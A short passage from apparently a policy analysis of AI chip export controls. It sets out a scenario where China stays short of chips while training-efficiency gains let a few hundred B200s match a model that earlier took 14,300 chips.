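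The rows can also conflict. For example, Huawei could still be below 5 percent in 2028 while training efficiency improves tenfold a year. The controls would then have kept China short of chips, as intended, but a few hundred B200s could train a model that took 14,300 two years earlier.
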